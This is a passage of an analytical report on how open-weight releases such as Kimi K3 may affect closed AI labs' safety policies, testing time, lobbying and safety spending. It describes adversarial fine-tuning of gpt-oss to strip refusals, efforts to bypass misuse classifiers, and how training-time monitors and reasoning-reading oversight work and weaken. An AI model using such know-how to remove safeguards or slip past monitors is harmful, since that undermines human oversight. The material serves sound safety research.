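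A request is more credible if it would also restrict the company making it. Anthropic's proposal for compulsory testing would let the government block Claude models too. Earlier that summer, after a disagreement with the White House over a security flaw, export controls had already forced Anthropic to take two of its models, Fable and Mythos, offline for nearly three weeks. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue. OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions.

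The same rule can still be harder on some companies than on others. Suppose that testing a model costs $5 million, an invented figure. That is 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but nearly 5% of Z.ai's revenue for all of 2025. The tests may also be harder for open models to pass. OpenAI argued in 2024 that testers should consider what a malicious user could do by retraining an open model, and that users can often remove its safeguards. A closed model with the same abilities might pass because its developer can watch for misuse. Treating the two differently reflects a real difference in risk, but it would also keep some competitors off the market. Exempting weaker models would spare most small developers, but not those whose near-frontier models limit closed labs' prices.

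Sacks argued that such rules would slow American companies while Chinese developers carried on, and that they would protect leading labs from competition. These criticisms partly conflict. If only American developers had to take the tests, Chinese developers such as Moonshot would avoid them, so the rules would not protect Anthropic from its strongest open-weight competitors. The charge of regulatory capture is more plausible for competition from American open-weight developers such as Meta, which would have to take the tests too. Testing would protect Anthropic from Chinese models only if China took part or the United States barred untested models.

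Anthropic's other two requests fit its commercial interest much more closely. It sells no chips and would lose nothing if others stopped distilling its models. In the earlier price-ceiling example, a better open model cut the lab's maximum price from $10 to $7. If chip controls had kept Chinese developers from building that model, the maximum price would have stayed at $10. The controls would also have protected the lab's prices in every country, not only in the United States, as an American ban would have.

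This makes Amodei's opposition to a ban less of a sacrifice than it first appears, but it is still the clearest case of a closed lab taking a position against its short-term interest. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, and he rejected it anyway while officials were considering one. Chip controls can't remove K3, which anyone can already download, whereas a ban could have given Anthropic some relief just before it listed its shares.

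There is much less reason to think Friar's advice in Dublin had a motive other than sales. It came after K3, required nothing of OpenAI and steered customers towards OpenAI's own products. The advice could still be right. A company's motive affects how much weight to give its word, but whether Chinese models are less secure has to be judged from tests such as those by CAISI and AISI.

### The same test for chip sellers and open-weight developers

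The companies that defend open weights do no better on these tests. In the industry letter, they ask the government to expand access to computing power, pay for shared data and tools, and avoid restrictions. All of this would help companies that sell chips or hosting, without imposing any duty on the signatories. They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but don't offer to test for them.

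Nvidia's position matches its interests especially well. Running the full version of K3 takes a cluster of Nvidia chips costing several million dollars, according to Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026). Nvidia has also invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models. It said that the world needs both open and closed models, but it sells chips to the developers of both.

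Open-weight developers also limit openness when it would cost them money. Willison (2026) reports that K3's licence requires a hosting business with revenue of over $20 million in any 12 months to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. Seven hosts offered K3 on OpenRouter on the day of its release, most at Moonshot's own price. If Moonshot charges hosts a fee, they have less room to undercut it, and K3 puts less pressure on closed labs' prices than a model anyone could host without paying a fee. Alibaba's executives say that its open Qwen models bring customers to its cloud service.

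China's commerce ministry called the American action against Chinese AI companies "discriminatory" and demanded that Washington reverse it, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

Some researchers criticize all sides. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, calls the debate "extremely opportunistic" and says that at times everyone involved seems to keep it shallow on purpose. Lambert's newsletter Interconnects argues that developers have an incentive to exaggerate what their models can do, and competitors to exaggerate the risks. It proposes independent evaluation as a solution, although it also signed the industry letter.

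### Pressure, lobbying and safety budgets

These statements are evidence that closed labs felt pressure. OpenAI reconsidered its policy on open weights within days of the DeepSeek sell-off, and Anthropic published its position on the day K3 became available to download. But the pressure had several sources. On 28 July employees of leading AI companies published a petition that asked the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Its 1,324 signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. Willison describes their concern as intense competitive pressure combined with AI's growing role in AI research. This concern fits competition among closed labs at least as well as competition with open-weight models.

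The statements also show what each company wanted from Washington, but they contain almost nothing about how much money, staff or computing time any lab devotes to safety. Whether a lab's warnings about open weights are sincere or selfish, it could be expanding or cutting its own testing.

The defences against distillation that Anthropic announced in October are a partial exception. It said outsiders could extract 90% to 99% less of its models' reasoning as a result, and admitted that the defences reduced its revenue and took a lot of engineering work. Chinese developers that publish their weights are among the reasons for this expense. But the defences protect Anthropic's lead as well as its safeguards, so counting them all as safety spending would exaggerate its safety effort.

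OpenAI's older documents come closest to linking sales with safety budgets. In 2020 it said that selling access "helps us pay for our ongoing AI research, safety, and policy efforts", which implies that lower sales could leave less for safety. But in 2024 it told the government that, for the largest models, testing for catastrophic risks costs "at most a small fraction" of development. If that is still true, a closed lab that loses revenue to open-weight models could save little money by cutting those tests and would gain more from the weeks saved.

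## Safety policies that depend on what competitors do

A closed lab may also do less safety work because a competitor's release has changed what the lab's own safety policy requires. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first safety framework, a policy on which dangers a company tests for and which safeguards it will apply. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research centre GovAI, that 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks by March 2026. Some of these frameworks let a company relax its safeguards, or delay stronger ones, if competitors lack similar protection.

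### Marginal risk

The usual justification for these policies is marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what available models and tools make possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack is 2% a year while every capable model has strong safeguards, and would rise to 5% if one closed lab removed its own. That lab's safeguards then prevent three percentage points of risk a year.

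Now suppose another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model without safeguards. The chance of an attack is then 5% if the closed lab keeps its safeguards and 5.5% if it removes them. The risk is higher than before, but the lab's safeguards now reduce it by only half a percentage point.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes marginal risk analysis as taking account of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". This reasoning fits open-weight models better than closed ones, because nobody can recall published weights, while a closed competitor can avoid the risk it poses by improving its safeguards or withdrawing its model.

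Labs also cite closed competitors when they argue that a capability is already available elsewhere. When American export controls forced Anthropic to take Fable and Mythos offline in June 2026, the company objected that the restricted capability was widely available elsewhere, including in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Next Web points out that the industry letter defending open weights used the same reasoning a month later.

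The main objection to marginal reasoning is that small additions accumulate, so every lab can use it to excuse a risk that they create together. Suppose there is no open-weight model, but two closed labs have both dropped their safeguards and the chance of an attack is 5.5%. Either lab can truthfully say that restoring only its own safeguards would lower that chance by just half a percentage point, but if both restored theirs, it would fall by 3.5 points.

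This objection is weaker when the other model is downloadable. If an open model of the same ability is available, two closed labs without safeguards might raise the chance to 5.8%, and restoring their safeguards could lower it only to 5%. Cooperation between the closed labs then lowers the chance by 0.8 percentage points instead of 3.5. But this calculation assumes that the open model is just as useful to an attacker, which was not true of Kimi K3 in long network attacks.

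### The commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, Anthropic had to apply a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If it couldn't do so in time, it would pause development and deployment.

The commitment always had an exception, whose wording Williams and Freund trace through two versions. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024, it widened the exception to cover any developer that passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to act. An open-weight model with dangerous abilities and no lasting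 safeguards would easily have met the 2024 condition, even if its developer had no bad intentions.

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, four months after DeepSeek released R1. The safeguards include classifiers, smaller models that screen requests and answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic did not respond to R1 by using its policy's exception for competitors' actions, though few people would have regarded R1 as a comparable danger.

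Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, it still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. It no longer promises security strong enough to stop governments from stealing its weights, and only recommends that level of security for the industry.

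Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors were careless. It now starts from less strict safeguards and must strengthen them if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead.

### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem, in which parties acting separately get worse results than they could by acting together. If one lab paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The paused lab would also lose the ability to do safety research on leading models. This resembles the earlier race model, in which a lab that takes more care risks losing to one that takes less.

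Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. Its tests were too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. American politics had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company, since the research organisation RAND judged that the strongest standard for protecting weights was "currently not possible". Only the collective action problem depends directly on competitors. Better tests or more government help would have solved part of the other problems.

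Critics saw the change as a broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads it as a commitment to safety only when Anthropic is in the lead, "unless they change their minds again". Williams and Freund were also worried at first. A lab that breaks a promise to pause attracts public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, and they doubted that a lab would face the same reaction for releasing a model after publishing a report that admits high risk. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting duties.

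They defend the change by arguing that Anthropic had three realistic options. It could have kept its promise and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used the exception, which would have given it a reason to play down its marginal risk. Or it could have admitted that it probably wouldn't pause, and published more information instead. They prefer the last option, partly because they never expected Anthropic to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, also argued that the old policy discouraged the company from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger costly safeguards or a pause.

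The defence is persuasive about honesty but less persuasive about the new default. If Anthropic lacked information about its competitors, the old policy required it to keep its own safeguards high, while the new one doesn't require it to delay. This difference could matter a lot, because Anthropic concedes that it often won't know enough to tell which situation it is in.

### What competitors can switch on and off

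Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, has an appendix on competitors. Its two duties to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if overall AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, if the effective scale of models normally grew 9-fold in a year, doubling the speed would mean growing about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

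| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model before anyone else | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Its competitors have strong safeguards | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | Delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
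| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is much better and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model in January and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one that year. Its safeguards aren't ready, so it must delay. In March, another developer unexpectedly publishes the weights of a highly capable model without safeguards. Anthropic no longer has a significant lead, so its duty to delay ends.

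Anthropic's duty to match careful competitors applies only if every competitor can argue that catastrophic risk is contained. The open-weight developer can't, so the duty does not take effect, even if OpenAI and Google both have excellent safeguards. Anthropic must still try to copy better safeguards that it can afford, but it may release its model in the meantime.

A closed model with poor safeguards would have the same effect at first, but its developer could later fix the safeguards, and Anthropic's duty to match competitors might then apply again. Copies of an open-weight model would stay in circulation, though the duty could still apply if the developer could show that the weights were safe to publish. In its July statement on open weights, Anthropic mentioned research with the company AE Studio on "modular training strategies" that might make such models safer.

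Closed competitors are more likely than open ones to end Anthropic's lead. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The best open-weight models are two to eight months behind the best public closed models, so another closed lab would usually catch up with Anthropic first. Open weights matter more for the duty to match careful competitors. Even if the few leading closed labs all adopted strong safeguards, perhaps under pressure from the same government, a single open-weight developer could still prevent the duty from applying.

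It would also be easier for Anthropic to learn that the duty doesn't apply than to learn that it does. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test whether its safeguards hold. But to establish that every competitor is careful, Anthropic would need strong evidence about their security and monitoring, which they keep private.

Much depends on Anthropic's judgement, because the policy doesn't define "competitor", "soon" or "significant lead". If "soon" means within six months, and another lab is usually four months behind, Anthropic would hardly ever have a lead that requires it to delay. If it means within one month, the duty to delay could apply often. Anthropic could also decide that a developer that gives its models away doesn't count as a competitor, which would change the result of the worked example.

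### Has any of this happened?

Anthropic judged that no model had crossed the research threshold by the summer of 2026. In its August risk report, it found that capabilities were growing faster than linearly but that progress had not doubled, according to the LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information*. An internal model scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, up from 54.8% for Mythos Preview (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*).

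These assessments are open to dispute. METR reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion, partly because the staff survey was weak. Anthropic can also change the threshold. In July 2026, it specified that the threshold would not be met if overall progress stayed constant, even if progress would have been much slower without AI, because it argued that such a trend might continue without accelerating. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic and other labs to modify their thresholds whenever a model crosses one in a way that seems harmless. A lab that does this can avoid a duty regardless of what its competitors do.

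The policy never mentions open-weight models. Anthropic fears a situation in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong safeguards. It writes that this "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 were already public when version 3.4 of the policy took effect, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 eight days later.

Even K3 would have changed little about what Anthropic's written policy requires. It was months behind the best closed models and far from able to automate AI research. The British and American institutes studied its hacking abilities, but Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for hacking. The commitment to keep ASL-3 protections doesn't depend on what competitors do, so under the current text Anthropic would not be entitled to remove its own classifiers because an open-weight model could help make a known biological weapon.

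### When Anthropic relies on marginal risk

The current policy still allows Anthropic to justify its decisions by marginal risk, but with conditions. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, and must acknowledge any significant risk from its models even if competitors' models make its own contribution small. If it believes that systems like its own create a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its marginal risk is lower, the report must also cover:

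- how its abilities and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors
- how the comparison affected its judgement of the risk
- what benefits come from keeping its models available or advancing further
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, in addition to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. The Trust is an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

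These rules make the argument harder to use quietly, but they don't limit how much risk the board can accept. An independent review is required only for heavily redacted reports on highly capable models, although the trust can also request one. In August, Anthropic reported on both the absolute and marginal risk of its models and concluded that the benefits of continuing justified the risks. Mowshowitz praised the report's openness but noted that Anthropic can't be objective about that conclusion.

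### Pausing without a duty to pause

In the same appendix, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations that the table doesn't cover. After readers questioned the wording of version 3.0, Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it was free to pause whenever it thought it should (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic did so that autumn. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as a delay to a release. Amodei also said that Anthropic had separately paused releases of new models while it improved its misuse classifiers.

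Amodei announced the delay less than four weeks after Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, so strong open-weight competition did not stop Anthropic from slowing down. This is only one case, and Anthropic can end a voluntary delay at any time. But it shows that the written duties don't reliably predict how cautious Anthropic will be.

Anthropic has also kept working towards safety goals that don't depend on competitors. One non-binding goal, set in February, was to become at least as good at bypassing its own chemical and biological weapons classifiers as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Kimi K3 had been available to download for over two months by then.

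Competition can also raise safety standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in a practice after a few candidates mention it. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and acknowledges that it works best for the leading company, which also speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that this leads other labs to join both the race on safety and the race on capabilities, and that even the highest safety standards are far too low.

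### Other companies' frameworks

The frameworks that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published in 2025 all take competitors' behaviour into account. Companies revise these documents often, so the comparison below applies to the versions cited by date.

| Framework | What triggers a change | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Another frontier developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards | Adjust the safeguards it requires for that kind of danger | Confirm the facts rigorously, avoid meaningfully increasing overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer |
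| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | Other organisations don't adopt similar protections | Reconsider whether to follow its own protocols | The clause sets no specific test |
| Meta's Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Existing models or tools already make a catastrophic scenario possible | Judge that its own model doesn't "uniquely enable" the scenario | The comparison is part of the ordinary risk assessment |

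OpenAI's clause is the most detailed, and any use of it should leave a public record because the company has to announce the change. However, its promise to stay more protective than the other developer means little if that developer has published its weights. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so almost any working safeguard on a closed model would be stronger. The main limit is the condition about overall risk, which raises the dispute over marginal risk again.

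Under Meta's approach, a competitor's release can affect whether a new Meta model crosses the threshold, without anyone invoking an exception, changing the policy or announcing an adjustment. If an earlier open-weight model already makes an attack possible, a new Meta model of similar ability isn't uniquely dangerous and may never cross the threshold.

xAI, which develops the Grok models, included a limit of another kind in its August 2025 framework. Its models had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests before release. The number doesn't depend on what other models will answer, so a competitor's release can't loosen it unless xAI rewrites it.

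### Legal minimums

State laws limit how quietly a company can weaken its framework. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with revenue above $500 million to have frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

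These duties apply whatever a lab's competitors do, but they mostly require labs to disclose information and follow a published policy. A Californian lab that wanted weaker safeguards after an open-weight release could adopt a weaker framework, explain why, and comply with the new version. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, so it can revise its voluntary policy without changing the documents the law requires.

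The laws may also not cover the developers whose releases would trigger the competitor clauses. Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million would put it well below New York's threshold, and it is unclear how the state could enforce its law against a Chinese company.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and the minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Meta and Nvidia publish open-weight models, so the accord covers some American open-weight developers. It doesn't cover Moonshot, DeepSeek or Z.ai.

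Williams and Freund argued in March that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done so. In June it proposed binding duties for developers of the most capable models (Anthropic (2026)), and in November Amodei called for a federal law that would include limits on the pace of development. Such a law would remove much of American labs' reason for having competitor clauses. It would work against foreign open-weight developers only with an international agreement or some way to keep them from catching up.

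### Which competitors prompted the changes?

The timing gives little reason to think open weights caused these revisions. Anthropic widened its exception in October 2024, three months before R1. Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B that July, only 71 days behind the frontier, but Anthropic didn't mention it in its published summary of the revision. OpenAI added its clause three months after R1, so a connection is possible, but the clause covers any frontier developer, not just those that release open weights.

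Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause almost five months before Kimi K3's announcement, so K3 can't have been the reason. None of the changes Anthropic lists for version 3.4 concerns competitors' releases.

The companies' explanations suggest that they are responding more to closed competitors and China than to open-weight releases. Amodei measured the setback from the six-week delay relative to other American frontier companies, and the leading ones all sell closed models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. China's strongest public models are mostly open-weight, which makes its progress easy to see, but American labs and policymakers would still fear losing the lead if Chinese developers kept their weights private.

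## Release dates, testing time and safety spending

A lab can launch a model sooner or test it for less time without changing its safety policy, so the policies alone can't show whether open-weight releases affect safety work. On 28 January 2025, the day after the DeepSeek sell-off, Sam Altman responded to R1 by calling it "an impressive model" and saying "We will pull up some releases", meaning that OpenAI would bring them forward. BGR guessed in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* that he meant o3, OpenAI's next large reasoning model.

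### Launch dates after R1 and K3

Outsiders can tell that a launch came early only if the lab had announced a later date. OpenAI had given rough dates for four models, mostly in Altman's posts.

| Model | Announced plan | Launch | Compared with the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | About two weeks from 17 January 2025 | 31 January 2025 | On time |
| o3 | Shortly after o3-mini (announced in December 2024) | 16 April 2025 | About two months late |
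| GPT-4.5 | Within weeks of 12 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | On time |
| GPT-5 | Within months of 12 February 2025 | 7 August 2025 | Probably late, since Altman announced a change of plan in April |

The plans for o3-mini and o3 are the best test because only they predate R1. Neither model was released early. OpenAI launched o3-mini three days after Altman's post, on the date it had already been aiming for.

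The case of o3 is less clear. In February, OpenAI cancelled o3's separate launch and said the model would become part of GPT-5. It reversed that decision in April, so users got o3 almost four months sooner than under the February plan. Altman attributed the reversal to GPT-5 being harder to put together than expected. In his post, he may also have been thinking of products with no announced date, such as the research agent that OpenAI launched on 2 February. The post is good evidence that R1 made OpenAI want to move faster, but the release dates don't confirm that OpenAI did.

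Another approach is to compare how often closed labs launched models before and after an open-weight release. But closed labs launch models so often that a launch within a month of R1 or K3 is very weak evidence of a response to it. Björkegren's sample of releases, used earlier to study bond yields, has 24 closed models in about 1,000 days, or one every 42 days. If launches happen at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the 30 days after any given date is 1 − e^(−30/42), or 51%. At one launch every two weeks, it is 88%.

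Comparing a lab's cheap models with its most expensive ones, which face less competition from open weights, helps separate the effect of an open-weight release from a general speed-up. Suppose that after the release, the average time between launches falls from 120 days to 90 for the cheap models and from 150 days to 130 for the expensive ones. The lab seems to have sped up its launches by about 20 days overall, which leaves 10 days that open weights might explain. This assumes that both gaps would otherwise have shrunk by the same amount. The estimate would also be shaky, because a lab launches so few models a year that each average would come from three or four gaps.

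The dates mostly rule out an effect of Kimi K3 on the leading models of the time. ANI's *Moonshot AI Launches Kimi K3 Model, Rivals US AI* (2026) already compares K3 with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so K3 could have sped up those two releases only if their developers had anticipated it. Anthropic launched a cheaper model eight days after the K3 announcement, which is too soon to have trained it in response but long enough to have moved the launch by a few days. The larger schedule changes that closed labs disclosed in the following months were delays.

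### Shorter testing at OpenAI

In April 2025, less than three months after R1's release, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). Testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and one called this "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

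Accounts of the Financial Times report differ on whom OpenAI was racing. City AM lists Google, Meta and xAI, while Windows Central mentions DeepSeek. But OpenAI was already rushing tests before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date, one day before Google's annual developer conference. Competition with Google more likely led to the short tests, although R1 may have made it harder to go back to longer ones.

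The comparison with GPT-4 also makes the change look worse than it was. OpenAI had few serious competitors when it tested GPT-4, and the model was a big step up from anything it had sold before. Testers of o3 could reuse methods and results from o1. Days are also a crude measure of effort. Ten people working for 60 days do 600 days of work and 60 people working for five days do 300, so the work falls by half when the calendar time falls by 92%.

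OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. A former technical employee had also criticised the testing of "checkpoints", versions of a model from before its training ends. OpenAI said these were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, The Decoder reports.

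The reply is reasonable for tests with a fixed set of questions, since software can run thousands of them overnight. It is less convincing for dangers that nobody has thought of yet. One GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities came to light only two months into testing. METR wrote that it tested o3 for OpenAI in "a relatively short time". Some gaps in testing had nothing to do with speed. Training a model further on a dangerous task is one way to find out what a determined attacker could do, but The Decoder points out that OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini gave such a result only for the older GPT-4o.

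### Outside evaluators in 2026

Labs don't publish the comparable figures needed to tell whether testing times recovered in 2026. System cards for new models describe tests and results but rarely give the number of days between the end of training and the launch.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's February risk report leaned heavily on a survey of only 16 staff because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests. Another month with the same tests would have added little. Anthropic needed harder tests, and developing those takes money and skilled people as well as time.

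Outside evaluators got much closer access that autumn. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would embed evaluators from several organisations and let them see what its own risk assessment teams see. In October it gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, the company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, these organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

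An evaluator who works inside the company all year depends much less on how many days the lab allows for testing before a launch. Embedded evaluators can also watch training and internal use, which a test of the finished product misses. The labs made these arrangements while open-weight competition was at its strongest, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro between the two announcements. Competition clearly didn't stop the labs from making these arrangements, but there is little sign that it prompted them. Anthropic presented its plan as part of Amodei's campaign to slow frontier development. OpenAI had to account for a recent incident, and both companies had promised the White House to hire outside auditors.

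### gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss is the clearest case of a closed lab changing what it released because of open-weight competitors, but even here there were other motives. People in the industry told Fortune (2025) that business customers also wanted the flexibility and transparency of open models. Gordon reports that Altman spoke of an "open AI stack created in the United States", which suggests that OpenAI also had the US government in mind.

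OpenAI released its open-weight model later than planned. Sam Altman announced the model at the end of March 2025 and postponed it in June, saying that the researchers had done something unexpected that was worth the wait. On 11 July, he postponed it again to run more safety tests, noting that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released them on 5 August.

Competition may also explain the second delay. Moonshot released Kimi K2, then one of the strongest open-weight models, on the day Altman announced the delay. OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to improve its own model before people compared the two. However, OpenAI published the results of unusually demanding tests, so safety was at least part of the reason.

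*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by OpenAI's researchers, describes how they took the part of an attacker with plenty of money and skill:

1. They trained the larger gpt-oss model further so that it would stop refusing dangerous requests.
2. They trained one version on biology tasks, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges.
3. They compared these versions with o3 and with other developers' open-weight models.

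The altered models did worse than o3, which was below the "High" level in OpenAI's safety framework in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss may have slightly increased what people could do in biology.

The last comparison is an example of marginal risk. The stronger the Chinese open-weight models were, the less risk gpt-oss added, and the easier it was for OpenAI to justify publishing it. Open-weight competition led OpenAI to release a model that it could never withdraw, and to run a difficult kind of test that the o3-mini report had left out for o3-mini. The extra testing went towards a risk that OpenAI would not have created if it had kept the weights private, so it isn't evidence that the company's other models became safer.

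### What labs disclose about safety spending

No closed lab regularly publishes figures for its safety spending, so researchers can't compare spending in the months before and after the release of R1 or K3. They have only a few numbers, which measure different things.

The best-known commitment to safety spending is OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to controlling AI systems much smarter than people, spread over four years. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units, so that it promised 20. If it used 100 units in the first year and tripled its use each year after that, it would use 4,000 units over the four years, and the promised 20 would be 0.5% of the total. Threefold growth is realistic, because Josh You finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on computing grows at about that rate.

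OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the computing power it was promised. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, left and complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". In August 2024 a former OpenAI researcher told Fortune that nearly half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term risks of advanced AI had left. This happened months before R1, when open-weight models put little pressure on OpenAI's prices, so the company's own priorities and its race with other closed labs explain it better than open-weight competition does.

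Anthropic more recently estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026)). Moonshot announced K3 in the middle of that week, but a figure for one week can't show whether the announcement changed that share. The figure also excludes the chips that serve customers, so it presumably leaves out the classifiers that screen their requests.

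A third figure comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which estimates that the company's new system for monitoring models during training and testing uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If that work used 30% of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring it would take another 6%. This estimate is unrelated to OpenAI's 2023 promise. Small detectors inspect every token a model generates and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. If a serious alert reaches the staff and they can't rule out a problem within 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the work.

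### The amount and the share

Safety spending can grow quickly in dollars while shrinking as a share of the budget. Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a rate of almost $40 billion a year. Suppose that safety took 20% of the 2023 total, and that in 2026 half of the total goes to research and development and 6% of that half goes to safety. Safety spending would then rise from about $87 million to almost $1.2 billion a year, while its share of the total would fall from 20% to 3%. Both the 20% and the half are invented for illustration.

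| | 2023 | 2026, at the third-quarter rate | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computing | $433 million | $40 billion | 92-fold |
| Safety's share | 20% | 3% | |
| Spending on safety | $87 million | $1.2 billion | 14-fold |
| Spending on everything else | $346 million | $38.8 billion | 112-fold |

Anthropic would then have multiplied its safety spending by 14 while cutting safety's share by 85%. The amount matters more for work such as checking whether a model can help make a biological weapon, which costs roughly the same however many customers the model has. For monitoring, the share matters more because the work grows with use.

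Even if the share devoted to safety holds steady, it may provide less protection over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that one of the main ways to check on models, reading the reasoning they write out as they work, is becoming less effective (Fortune (2026)).

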